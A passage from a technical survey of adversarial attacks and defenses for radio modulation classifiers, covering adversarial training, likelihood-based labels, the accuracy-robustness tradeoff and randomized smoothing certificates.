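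No training can help much with some classes. On RML2016.10a, attacks on the ordinary VT-CNN2 variant mostly pushed signals into classes with similar constellations, such as from BPSK to PAM4, which has four points on a line. Adversarial training at 20 dB made the network much more robust overall, but the network could no longer tell 16QAM from 64QAM, even without an attack. Maroto and colleagues conclude that a 20 dB perturbation can turn one of these two modulations into the other, so even the best possible defense can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

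The spacing of the constellation points supports this. When both constellations have an average power of 1, the I and Q values of a 16QAM point are each 0.13 to 0.15 away from the nearest values in the 64QAM grid. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal can move each value by 0.07, about half that distance, which leaves the point roughly as close to one constellation as to the other.

The remaining robustness appears to be real and not a result of masked gradients. Accuracy falls steadily as the attack gets stronger, as expected when gradients are not masked. Maroto and colleagues also generated new signals at an SNR of 20 dB and perturbed them with FGSM to make the network classify them as BPSK. On the ordinary network, the perturbation moved the points of a BPSK signal in seemingly random directions. On the adversarially trained network, it reduced their spread along the Q axis, where a BPSK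 signal should have almost no energy. The perturbation also pushed the points of a QPSK signal further towards the BPSK points on the trained network than on the ordinary one, yet only the ordinary network classified the signal as BPSK. The trained network's gradient therefore produces changes that are relevant to the task. However, the accuracy figures come from a single attack method, PGD, and a broader set of attacks such as AutoAttack might lower them.

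### When the perturbation has to cross a channel

Maroto and colleagues repeated the tests with random noise at an SNR of 20 dB added after the perturbation.

| Network | Training | SPR 25 dB, then noise | SPR 20 dB, then noise | SPR 15 dB, then noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-CNN2 variant | Ordinary | 13.1% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, 20 dB | 30.3% | 26.8% | 15.9% |
| VT-CNN2 variant | Adversarial, 15 dB | 30.8% | 28.8% | 22.7% |
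| ResNet | Ordinary | 34.1% | 25.1% | 15.4% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, 20 dB | 34.0% | 32.8% | 29.3% |
| ResNet | Adversarial, 15 dB | 30.1% | 29.6% | 28.1% |

The noise disrupts attacks on the ordinary ResNet but changes the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by about two points at most, so training provides less benefit. Against a 25 dB attack followed by noise, the ordinary ResNet scores 34.1% and the one trained at 20 dB scores 34.0%, so training lowers clean accuracy by 24.7 points without improving accuracy against this attack. Against a 15 dB attack with noise, training still adds 13.9 points. The small network benefits from training at all three strengths.

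These tests simulate the channel by adding noise. Li and colleagues instead transmitted real signals and recorded more than 30 million samples from 21 modulation schemes indoors and outdoors. They distrust the public datasets, partly because many windows of two analog modulations in RML2016.10a contain only noise, even at SNRs of 4 to 18 dB.

Their version of adversarial training ties the strength of the perturbation to the noise in the recordings. The program calculates a PGD perturbation p′, scales it to

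p = √(E_n / E_p′) · p′,

where E_n and E_p′ are the energies of the noise and the unscaled perturbation, and uses the largest absolute value in p as the new limit ε. The perturbation therefore has the same energy as the noise, or a PNR of 0 dB.

Li and colleagues compared noise-adaptive training with the SafeAMC procedure under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. On indoor recordings, their transformer scored 71.20% with noise-adaptive training and 66.32% with SafeAMC, while VT-CNN2 scored 62.18% and 54.10%. The gaps were similar on outdoor recordings. Part of the advantage may come from training at the same perturbation strength used in the test, since Li and colleagues also keep their attack perturbations at the noise level. Adversarial training also improved accuracy under AutoAttack and under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a very small perturbation that causes an error.

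They then calculated perturbations on the adversarially trained transformer and transmitted them from a second radio.

| Location | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, simulated attack | Adversarial training, simulated attack | Adversarial training, attack over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, clear line of sight | 92.57% | 5.31% | 67.51% | 20.97% |
| Indoors, clear line of sight | 81.67% | 6.94% | 71.20% | 49.37% |
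| Indoors, no line of sight | 83.59% | 6.13% | 67.87% | 50.59% |

The over-the-air results are much worse than the simulated ones, although noise and imperfect timing should make a real attack weaker. A likely reason is that the network also had to classify newly recorded signals. In a separate test without any attack, the transformer averaged only 55% to 58% accuracy in locations where it had not been trained. Some of the loss in the last column is therefore probably due to the change in conditions rather than the attack.

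### Estimating the strength of the attack first

An attacker may use perturbations of a different size from those used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained VT-CNN2 on a mixture of clean RML2016.10a signals and FGSM perturbations of a single size, ε = 0.005. This improved accuracy against attacks of similar size but reduced it against much weaker ones. The SafeAMC networks show no such weakness at 25 dB, a third of the perturbation power used in their lighter training. Possibly, Zhang and colleagues' network learned to recognise stored perturbations of a particular size.

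Their remedy first uses an estimator network to assign the received signal to one of four perturbation sizes (0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005), then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that size. Signals in this dataset have small amplitudes, so the three nonzero sizes correspond to SPRs of roughly 16, 6.5 and 2 dB. The estimator picks the correct size 72% of the time and is within one size 96.75% of the time. It mistakes 31% of clean signals for attacked ones, which may contribute to the lower clean accuracy at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB. At high SNR, clean accuracy is about 76%.

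With this defense, VT-CNN2's accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.005 rises from about 10% to about 60%. However, the perturbations were computed from the original network, before retraining. An attacker who knew about the defense could use the retrained classifiers' gradients, choose a perturbation size between the four trained values, or try to make the estimator select the wrong classifier. The same accuracy against such an attacker would be remarkable, because at an SPR of 2 dB the attacker has enough power to move every 16QAM point onto a QPSK point, making the two classes look the same.

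Zhang and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge only of the undefended network. The table shows VT-CNN2's accuracy at an SNR of 16 dB under DeepFool, an attack that moves a signal in small steps towards the nearest wrong class until the classifier's answer changes.

| What the attacker knows about the undefended classifier | SPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 15.74 dB | 17.32% |
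| The exact design, but not the weights | 15.65 dB | 43.70% |
| The types and order of layers, but not their sizes | 13.18 dB | 46.64% |
| Only that it is a convolutional network | 8.34 dB | 47.17% |
| Nothing (the attacker uses a recurrent network) | 14.59 dB | 63.23% |

In a further scenario, on a different dataset of Wi-Fi and cellular signals, the attacker trained on different data from the defender.

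In the second row, the attacker's network differs from the target only in its random starting weights, but this alone raises accuracy from 17% to 44%. Retraining a classifier also changes its weights, so if it is tested on perturbations computed before retraining, some of the improvement may not come from robustness. The effect depends on the attack. FGSM perturbations computed on a network with different starting weights did almost as much damage as those computed on the target itself.

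Zhang and colleagues also compared their two-step defense with two others under FGSM perturbations. An autoencoder that cleans the signal reached about 50% accuracy at high SNR with ε = 0.001, but fell to nearly 10% as the attack grew stronger. Averaging the outputs of six networks, three that take I/Q samples and three that take the signal's spectrum, worked better than the two-step defense at SNRs from −10 to 5 dB. Above 5 dB, averaging reached nearly 50%, while the two-step defense reached over 60%. The two-step defense had an advantage in this comparison because its classifiers had trained on FGSM perturbations of exactly the sizes used in the test.

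### Does it only protect against familiar attacks?

A common objection to adversarial training is that the network learns to resist little beyond the attack it trained on. Zhang and colleagues' results support this. Training on FGSM perturbations improved accuracy under DeepFool by only 8 points at SNRs above 0 dB, while training on DeepFool perturbations raised it to 57% at high SNR.

The objection is weaker against the min-max procedure. If PGD comes close to the worst perturbation within the limit, another method searching within the same limit should not find a much worse one. Mądry and colleagues' experiments on images give some support for this, as do Li and colleagues' tests with AutoAttack. But the argument does not apply to larger perturbations or to a different kind of limit. It also fails if the training attack is too weak, as single-step FGSM often is.

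**Removing harmful samples.** Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, retrain the classifier after an attack has appeared. They call their method SHAP-AFT, and it has three stages:

1. A detector network decides whether a signal has been attacked. Signals that it considers clean go to the original classifier.
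2. For attacked signals, the defender works out which time steps do the most harm and deletes them.
3. The defender fine-tunes the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with the same time steps missing.

The second stage uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input values, and the result is the probability f that the network gives to the correct class. The Shapley value of input i is

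Φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where F is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. It is the average change in f when input i joins a group of other inputs. A negative value means that the input tends to lower the probability of the correct class. With 256 inputs there are far too many subsets to try, so Dong and colleagues use an approximation based on gradients. They add up the values for I and Q at each time step over 330 labeled signals, and delete the time steps with the most negative totals. They do not delete every negative one, because a time step that harms one modulation may help to identify another.

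The experiments used RML2016.10a signals with SNRs above 7 dB. At the highest nominal limit, ε = 0.1, SHAP-AFT beat the undefended classifier by about 25 points under FGSM, 34 under PGD and 51 under the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. The gains under BIM at the four limits from 0.025 to 0.1 were about 15, 38, 49 and 51 points. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, SHAP-AFT beat ordinary adversarial training and random smoothing by more than 20 points each. Plain adversarial training with PGD was competitive up to ε = 0.025, the perturbation size used in training, but not at ε = 0.1.

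Some of these attacks were much weaker than their limits allowed. PGD took ten steps of 0.001, so even with a limit of 0.1 it could move a value by only 0.01, plus a random starting shift of up to 0.03. BIM could move a value by at most 0.04. The perturbations also targeted the original classifier, and Dong and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and the deleted time steps. Since the defense deletes the same time steps from every signal, such an attacker could put all the perturbation's energy into the remaining ones.

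SHAP-AFT also needs labeled signals that have passed through the same attack. Using 40 of them instead of 330 lowered accuracy by 8.69 points at ε = 0.1, so the number needed is manageable, but an eavesdropper has no cooperating transmitter to send them. The method is therefore more a way to recover from an attack than a protection against an unfamiliar one.

**Training on many attacks.** In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) use meta-learning to try to prepare the classifier for attacks. Meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. Here, each task pairs an attack method with a substitute network used to calculate the perturbations. Five methods and 11 networks make 55 pairs, with 50 for training and five for testing.

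For each training task, the program splits the perturbed signals into a support set and a query set. It first takes one or more trial steps on the support set,

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_support(θ),

and then changes the original weights according to how well the trial weights θ′ do on the query set:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ L_query(θ′).

The step sizes are α and β. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which optimizes the weights to work on the training attacks directly, this procedure optimizes them to work after a little adaptation.

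The second phase, domain adaptation, adjusts the classifier to new radio conditions. A second network learns to predict from the classifier's internal features whether a signal came from the old or new conditions. The classifier learns to recognise modulations while making this prediction as difficult as possible, so its features depend less on the conditions. This phase uses many unlabeled signals and five or ten labeled ones per class.

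Owfi and colleagues trained on RML2016.10a and tested on seven shared modulations from RML2018.01a, so both the attack pairs and the channel conditions were new. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| First phase | No adaptation | Fine-tuning on 10 labeled signals per class | Domain adaptation with 10 labeled signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| Clean signals | 20.4% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
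| Adversarial training | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning on attacked signals | 46.4% | 54.8% | 60.9% |

The results without adaptation test the objection best, because the signals used for adaptation already contain the attack. Without adaptation, meta-learning scores 12.4 points higher than ordinary adversarial training. It takes 610 seconds to train before deployment, compared with 420 for adversarial training, but then needs only five labeled signals per class to match the accuracy of adversarial training with domain adaptation using 15.

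The experiment shows that robustness carries over to new combinations and new conditions, but it does not test a new kind of attack. Each attack method belongs to 11 pairs and the test set contains only five, so every method in the "unseen" pairs also appeared in training. All the attacks were transferred from substitute networks by an attacker who knew neither the classifier's weights nor the defense, and the results may not hold against someone who did.

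Two other proposals from 2025 build some resistance into the classifier's design. In *Adversarial Robust Modulation Recognition Guided by Attention Mechanisms*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a transformer's attention weights, which measure how much each feature contributes, to discard unimportant features that might carry a perturbation. They report that the network resists several existing attacks when combined with adversarial training. Their abstract does not state whether the attacker knew which features the network discards. An attacker without that knowledge may waste energy perturbing discarded features, so the result is hard to interpret.

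Nasr, de Araujo-Filho and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Neural Network for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, replace fixed weights with probability distributions. A penalty on the variance of the weights makes extreme values less likely, and a flexible prior distribution controls how skewed the weights are and how often large ones occur. They tested the network against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network, using FGSM, PGD and an automatic version of PGD. They found the Bayesian network more robust than conventional classifiers when the perturbation was weak compared with the noise (a low PNR). If the network draws new weights for each signal, a strong test must also average the gradient over many draws, as with other randomized defenses.

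## Why does robust training lower accuracy on clean signals?

Adversarial training at an SPR of 20 dB lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy on RML2018.01a by about 25 points. No training method could avoid all of this loss, because a perturbation of that strength can make some modulations look the same. The rest of the loss depends on the network, the training procedure and the labels. These causes are easier to separate for modulation than for photographs, because if the receiver knows the channel, there is a formula for the probability that a signal has a given modulation, and it defines the best possible classifier. No such formula exists for the content of photographs.

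### The maximum likelihood rule

The maximum likelihood rule picks the modulation under which the received signal is most probable. Suppose a receiver has converted its samples into N symbols, r₁ to r_N, and only Gaussian noise of power N₀ has moved them away from the constellation points. Ozdemir, Varshney and colleagues (2012), in *Asymptotic Properties of Likelihood Based Linear Modulation Classification Systems*, give the likelihood of modulation i as

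p(r | i) = ∏ₙ (1/Mᵢ) Σₘ (1/πN₀) exp(−|rₙ − sₘ|² / N₀),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the Mᵢ points of the constellation. For each symbol, the formula turns the distance to every point into a probability density and averages the results. It then multiplies these averages over all symbols. If every modulation was equally likely beforehand, dividing p(r | i) by the sum of all the likelihoods gives the probability of modulation i.

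The factor 1/Mᵢ lets the rule distinguish QPSK from 8PSK, even though the four QPSK points are also 8PSK points. When noise is low, each symbol that lies on one of these four points doubles the likelihood of QPSK relative to 8PSK. Ten such symbols multiply it by 1,024, because an 8PSK transmitter has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of sending ten symbols in a row from those four points.

Ozdemir and colleagues prove that the rule's error rate approaches zero at any SNR as the number of symbols grows. Noise therefore limits accuracy only because real windows are short. A calculated perturbation can push every symbol in a harmful direction, so averaging over a longer window does not remove it.

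The rule is hard to use in the field because a receiver that does not cooperate with the transmitter rarely knows the signal's gain, phase and noise power. It can search for the best-fitting values under each candidate modulation, but the search is difficult and may stop at the wrong values. It can also average over all possible values. One exact way of doing this sums over every possible symbol sequence, and there are about 8 × 10²⁸ sequences for 16 symbols of 64QAM. Both methods assume that the receiver knows the timing, frequency offset and pulse shape. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022) add in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification* that even small errors in the channel parameters greatly reduce the rule's accuracy.

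### How much power turns 16QAM into 64QAM?

The following calculation is this report's own and assumes noiseless symbols with an average power of 1, no pulse shaping, a receiver given the signal's scale, phase and timing, and an attacker who knows the transmitted symbols.

The I and Q values of 16QAM are then ±0.316 and ±0.949, and those of 64QAM are ±0.154, ±0.463, ±0.772 and ±1.080. The 64QAM value nearest to 0.316 is 0.463, a distance of 0.147. The one nearest to 0.949 is 1.080, a distance of 0.131. Both 16QAM values are equally common and each symbol has an I and a Q value, so moving every 16QAM point to the nearest 64QAM point takes a power of

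2 × (0.147² + 0.131²) / 2 = 0.0388,

or an SPR of 14.1 dB. Moving the points halfway takes a quarter of that power, or an SPR of about 20.1 dB. Each point is then equally far from both constellations, and a classifier that gives the two likelihoods equal treatment, comparing only distances, cannot choose between them. The full rule still favors 16QAM because of the factor 1/Mᵢ, so the attacker would have to push somewhat further.

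Another classifier might still recognize the shifted 16QAM signal, because the signal never comes near some of the 64QAM points. To defeat every classifier, the attacker has to perturb signals of both classes. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) prove a lower bound on the error such an attacker can force. They pair each signal of one class with a signal of the other. If the attacker can perturb both members of a pair into the same signal, any classifier gets at most one of them right. If this is possible for a fraction q of the pairs in the pairing that most favors the attacker, every classifier has an error rate of at least q/2 under attack.

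For 16QAM and 64QAM the best pairing is simple, because each 16QAM point is the nearest one for exactly four 64QAM points. If both signals move halfway, they meet at an SPR of 19.2 dB. From that strength on, no classifier can beat a coin flip on this pair, however many symbols it receives. The same calculation for other pairs gives these values:

| Pair | SPR needed to move the denser constellation onto the sparser | SPR at which both meet halfway |
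|---|---|---|
| BPSK and QPSK | 2.3 dB | 8.3 dB |
| QPSK and 16QAM | 6.8 dB | 12.8 dB |
| 16QAM and 64QAM | 13.2 dB | 19.2 dB |
| 64QAM and 256QAM | 19.3 dB | 25.3 dB |

A 20 dB perturbation is therefore more than enough to merge 64QAM with 256QAM, but not quite enough to merge 16QAM with 64QAM. The shortfall is slightly larger if the attack limits the change to each I and Q value, as most PGD attacks do, because 16QAM and 64QAM then merge completely only at 18.0 dB.

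Noise hides most of the remaining difference. With 16 symbols, a limit on each value and an SPR of 20 dB, no classifier can be right more than 75% of the time on this pair at an SNR per symbol of 18 dB, or more than 60% at 10 dB. Without an attack, the likelihood rule would almost always be right at 18 dB.

These limits largely explain why the SafeAMC network stopped separating the two classes. Maroto and colleagues concluded that no defense could do better than chance on these classes. That conclusion is slightly too strong for long, noiseless signals of known scale, but nearly true for the short, noisy windows of RML2016.10a.

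Better training cannot remove the whole loss of accuracy for dense constellations at 20 dB, but it seems that it could for photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They attribute the loss to current training methods.

### Why the damage reaches unattacked signals

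Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because its loss counts only perturbed signals. If no classifier can separate two perturbed classes, such as 16QAM and 64QAM, the lowest loss comes from giving each a probability of 50%. The loss doesn't reward the network for separating the clean versions, even though it could in principle do so. With 11 equally common modulations, failing to separate one pair lowers clean accuracy by up to 9 points.

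Accuracy can also fall when the classes do not overlap completely. Bhagoji and colleagues show this for two classes with Gaussian noise and an attacker who can change every feature by up to β. If these changes can erase a feature's difference between the classes, the most robust classifier ignores that feature, even though it would help on clean data.

In an invented example, one strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 100 weak features average +0.1 and −0.1. Each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1.

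| Best classifier for | Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | All 101 | 92% | 74% |
| Attacked data | Only the strong one | 84% | 82% |

No classifier can reach both 92% clean accuracy and 82% robust accuracy in this setting. A similar tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy applies to a modulation classifier that combines weak evidence from hundreds of samples.

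### What the networks respond to

The likelihood rule also gives a standard for judging what a network has learned. The most efficient way to make a QPSK signal look like BPSK is to move each symbol towards the nearest BPSK point. If a network relies on the constellation, perturbations calculated from its gradient should move the symbols in roughly the same way.

Maroto and colleagues tested this with the VT-CNN2 variant on 16 digital modulations at an SNR of 20 dB. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy on clean signals, but a PGD attack at an SPR of 20 dB lowered accuracy to 4.8%. A perturbation designed to raise the probability of BPSK moved most symbols of a QPSK signal in the wrong direction. The network had evidently learned other patterns that identify the modulation in clean data but are easy to disturb.

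Adversarial training brought the network only part of the way to the likelihood rule. The SafeAMC perturbation narrowed a BPSK signal along the Q axis but not the I axis, whereas the rule would narrow it along both. Maroto and colleagues suggest that the network relied on Q because only BPSK and PAM4 have almost no energy there, which makes Q much more informative than I. Their plots show a single BPSK signal and a single QPSK signal, so they illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

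A test with only BPSK, QPSK, 16QAM and 64QAM is better evidence that ordinary networks are more vulnerable than they need to be. PGD at an SPR of 25 dB reduced the accuracy of the VT-CNN2 variant from 100% to 50.0%, and that of the ResNet from 100% to 39.3%. These four constellations are still well separated at 25 dB, so a classifier that used the symbol positions properly should lose far less accuracy.

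### Training with likelihood-based labels

An ordinary training label gives one modulation a probability of 100%, even if noise has made the signal impossible to identify. In maximum likelihood distillation, Maroto and colleagues replace this label with the probabilities from the likelihood rule. For example, a noisy signal might get a label of 60% 16QAM and 40% 64QAM. They can calculate these probabilities because they generate the training signals and know the channel. After training, the network needs neither the rule nor knowledge of the channel.

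The adversarial version first perturbs the signal with PGD, then calculates the label from the perturbed signal, treating the perturbation as extra Gaussian noise. If an attack has moved a 16QAM signal halfway to 64QAM, the network learns to output an uncertain prediction instead of a confident 16QAM one.

The 2022 paper contains two errors that matter for anyone repeating the experiment. Its printed formula applies the factor 1/Mᵢ once per signal, but the factor should apply to every symbol, as it does in the formula of Ozdemir and colleagues. The paper then converts likelihoods to probabilities by dividing their logarithms, when it should divide the likelihoods themselves. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiments used the printed version.

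Maroto and colleagues generated 234,000 training signals and 26,000 test signals, each with 1,024 samples, from 20 modulations at SNRs from −6 to 18 dB. Six of the modulations, including the analog ones, kept their ordinary labels because the formula does not apply to them. The classifier was a ResNet. The perturbations for both training and testing came from a white-box PGD attack with seven steps and an SPR of 20 dB. For comparison, Maroto and colleagues also trained networks with ordinary labels after discarding every signal for which the likelihood rule gave the wrong modulation.

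The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. In the middle column, the number of samples per symbol and the transmitter's filter also vary. The last column adds Rayleigh and Rician fading, which model how reflections in the channel change the signal's strength and phase.

| Training | Gaussian channel | Gaussian channel, varied transmitter | With fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9% / 19.5% | 85.8% / 20.6% | 78.3% / 18.9% |
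| Ordinary, likelihood labels | 86.6% / 27.3% | 86.6% / 24.1% | 78.4% / 20.0% |
| Adversarial | 57.4% / 54.7% | 59.6% / 55.5% | 50.7% / 47.2% |
| Adversarial, wrong signals discarded | 64.5% / 58.4% | 65.0% / 59.2% | 48.5% / 45.6% |
| Adversarial, likelihood labels | 67.0% / 59.4% | 66.3% / 59.7% | 54.1% / 46.9% |

On the Gaussian channel, adversarial training with ordinary labels lowers clean accuracy by 28.5 points. Likelihood labels recover 9.7 of those points and also raise robust accuracy by 4.7 points, so at least a third of the loss was avoidable. Discarding the misleading signals accounts for 7.1 of the 9.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.7 of the 4.7 in robust accuracy, although Maroto and colleagues stress the value of teaching the network to be uncertain.

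With fading, calculated labels raise clean accuracy by only 3.4 points over ordinary labels and do not improve robust accuracy. The formula for the labels covers only Gaussian channels, so the program calculates them from a version of the signal without fading. These labels can be too confident, because the network must classify the signal without information about the channel. The program also perturbs the unfaded signal before calculating the label. When Maroto and colleagues skipped this step, clean accuracy fell to 49.0% and robust accuracy to 45.1%, lower than with ordinary labels.

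The robust accuracies are probably too high, because seven-step PGD is a fairly weak test and the adversarially trained networks had trained against the same attack. Labels that discourage confidence may also shrink the gradients that PGD uses. That could explain part of the rise in robust accuracy from 19.5% to 27.3% under ordinary training, where the network never saw a perturbed signal. AutoAttack would be a better test because one of its losses does not depend on the scale of the class scores.

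Even with likelihood labels, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy 19 points below ordinary training, and all of this loss may be unavoidable. Under the same assumptions as the 16QAM calculation, a 20 dB perturbation can turn 32PSK, 64PSK and 128PSK into 256PSK, because no point has to move by more than 0.098. A classifier can then be right about only one of these four classes, so it loses three. The merger of 64QAM and 256QAM loses one more, which brings the total loss to as many as four of the 20 classes, or 20 points.

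Most of the remaining loss could therefore be unavoidable, but the comparison is rough. Other overlapping pairs would add to the 20 points, while noise would reduce them by making some classes inseparable before any attack. Noise should make 128PSK and 256PSK nearly impossible to tell apart at every SNR in this experiment, so the ordinary network's 85.9% clean accuracy also seems surprisingly high.

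### Should the permitted SPR depend on the modulation?

Maroto and colleagues propose setting a different perturbation limit for each modulation, based on the other modulations the classifier must recognise. If a perturbation really turns 16QAM into 64QAM, the original label is wrong, and the network learns nothing useful from it. Judging by the distances above, a limit of 25 dB would keep 16QAM and 64QAM apart, while BPSK and QPSK could tolerate 10 dB.

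Setting a separate power limit for each modulation makes good sense for training, but it would be misleading as a measure of security, because a real attacker has no reason to use less power against 16QAM than against BPSK. A test with separate limits measures how close a classifier comes to the best possible one, but a defender also needs to know the accuracy at a single power that the attacker can reach.

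Some training methods already vary the limit, not by modulation but from one signal to the next. In *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification*, each training signal starts with a small limit, which grows only as long as the network still classifies the perturbed signal correctly. Signals close to another class therefore keep weak perturbations. The label also becomes less certain as the limit ε grows:

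ỹ = (1 − cε) y + cε u,

where y is the ordinary label, u spreads the probability over all classes and c is a constant.

On 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, this training gave a clean accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 74.5% for the undefended network. With so few signals, the one-point difference could be chance, but the results don't show the large loss seen in SafeAMC. Under white-box PGD at an SPR of 20 dB, the network was 17% more accurate than one trained with softened labels and random noise. The smaller perturbations may have reduced robustness somewhat, but the paper does not compare this training on its own with adversarial training at a fixed strength.

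*The influence of data on adversarial robustness* (Maroto Morales, 2024) describes a related method for images called PUMA. It removes the training images furthest from the classifier's decision boundary and adjusts the perturbation limit for images that might otherwise change class. PUMA significantly improved accuracy while keeping robustness about the same.

To hide its modulation, a transmitter can also change its signal by more than a small perturbation. In *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, Wang and Wang (2026) divide the points of a dense constellation into groups, one for each symbol of a sparser modulation. To send a symbol, the transmitter picks a random point from that symbol's group. With QPSK data and a 16QAM constellation, each symbol has four possible points. If all four are equally likely, the transmitted signal has exactly the statistics of 16QAM. The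 intended receiver knows the groups and can recover the data, though with more bit errors because the points are closer together. An eavesdropper's classifier that outputs 16QAM is correct about the transmitted signal, and robust training would not help it find the underlying QPSK data.

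## What does randomized smoothing guarantee?

Randomized smoothing guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change a classifier's answer to a particular signal. This guarantee follows from a theorem, so it holds against attacks that nobody has tried and against an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers the receiver will draw. Adversarial training, by contrast, offers only a measured accuracy, which a better attack can lower. The guarantee does not mean that the answer is right, and it often covers only small perturbations.

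### From noisy copies to an answer

Smoothing starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier on top of it:

1. During training, the program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every I and Q value.
2. To classify a received signal, the receiver makes n copies and adds fresh noise of the same strength to each.
3. The base classifier labels every copy, and the receiver counts the labels as votes.
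4. A statistical test or a confidence bound shows how far the receiver can trust the count.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, the receiver outputs the class with the most votes. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

With f for the base classifier and ε for the noise, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

This probability is the share of votes that class c would get from infinitely many copies. A receiver can only estimate this probability from n copies, so the receiver needs steps 4 and 5.

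The network needs to be trained with noise because the noisy copies differ a lot from the original signal, and a network trained only on clean inputs may classify them badly. In a window of 256 values, the noise has a typical L2 norm of 16σ. Kim and colleagues note that the change is smaller for radio than for photographs because received signals already contain noise.

### Why a small perturbation cannot overturn the vote

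The theorem comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Suppose the leading class gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and every other class gets at most p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the inverse normal function, the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.64. If the leading class gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, R is 1.46σ. If the runner-up's share is unknown, the cautious assumption is that it gets all the remaining votes. The formula then reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), or 1.28σ.

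This holds because the noisy copies form a round cloud of points centered on the signal, and a perturbation shifts the cloud without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much.

The exact radius comes from the worst possible base classifier. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the base classifier labels 90% of the original cloud as A. Shifting the cloud does the most damage if the 10% labeled B contains the points whose density increases by the largest factor. These are the points furthest along the direction of the shift. The worst-case classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, 1.28σ from the original center.

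After a shift of 0.5σ, the center is 0.78σ from the boundary and A still gets 78% of the votes. Only after a shift of 1.28σ does its share fall to half. Any other base classifier that gives A 90% of the original votes does at least as well. In general, a perturbation δ leaves A with a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With more than two classes, the runner-up's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The two shares are equal when ‖δ‖₂ reaches R.

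The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the theorem applies to both a small convolutional network and a large transformer. Any processing after the noise is added counts as part of the base classifier, so it does not weaken the guarantee. For example, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) describes a smoothed classifier for Wi-Fi measurements that sets negative values to zero after adding the noise.

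R is the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond that distance. Real networks usually keep their answers somewhat beyond R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and changed the certified answer for 17% of the images with perturbations of up to 1.5R, and for 53% with perturbations of up to 2R.

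More noise increases the radius for a given vote share but also makes the copies harder to classify. The table shows the result on ImageNet, using the best noise level that Cohen and colleagues found for each radius. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
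| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

### Prediction and certification

Cohen and colleagues describe two procedures that use noisy copies of an input. Prediction determines the smoothed classifier's output, and certification also determines a perturbation size within which that output cannot change. The two are easy to confuse because both use a vote, may abstain and come with a confidence level.

To predict a class, the receiver counts the votes for the two leading classes and computes the p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. If the p-value is at most a chosen limit α, the receiver outputs the leading class. This keeps the chance of outputting a class other than the smoothed classifier's true answer to at most α, but it doesn't provide a radius.

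To certify a prediction, the receiver first guesses the leading class from a small batch of copies, typically 100. It then uses a separate, much larger batch to calculate a lower bound on that class's true vote share. The batches must be separate because a class that leads the first batch by luck would have an inflated share there. If the lower bound is above one half, the receiver outputs the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that the receiver outputs a radius within which the answer can change is at most α.

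Certifying a large radius requires many copies, even if all of them agree. If the true vote share is p, the chance that all n votes go to the class is pⁿ. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this chance is 5%. The table gives the largest radius that each number of copies can certify.

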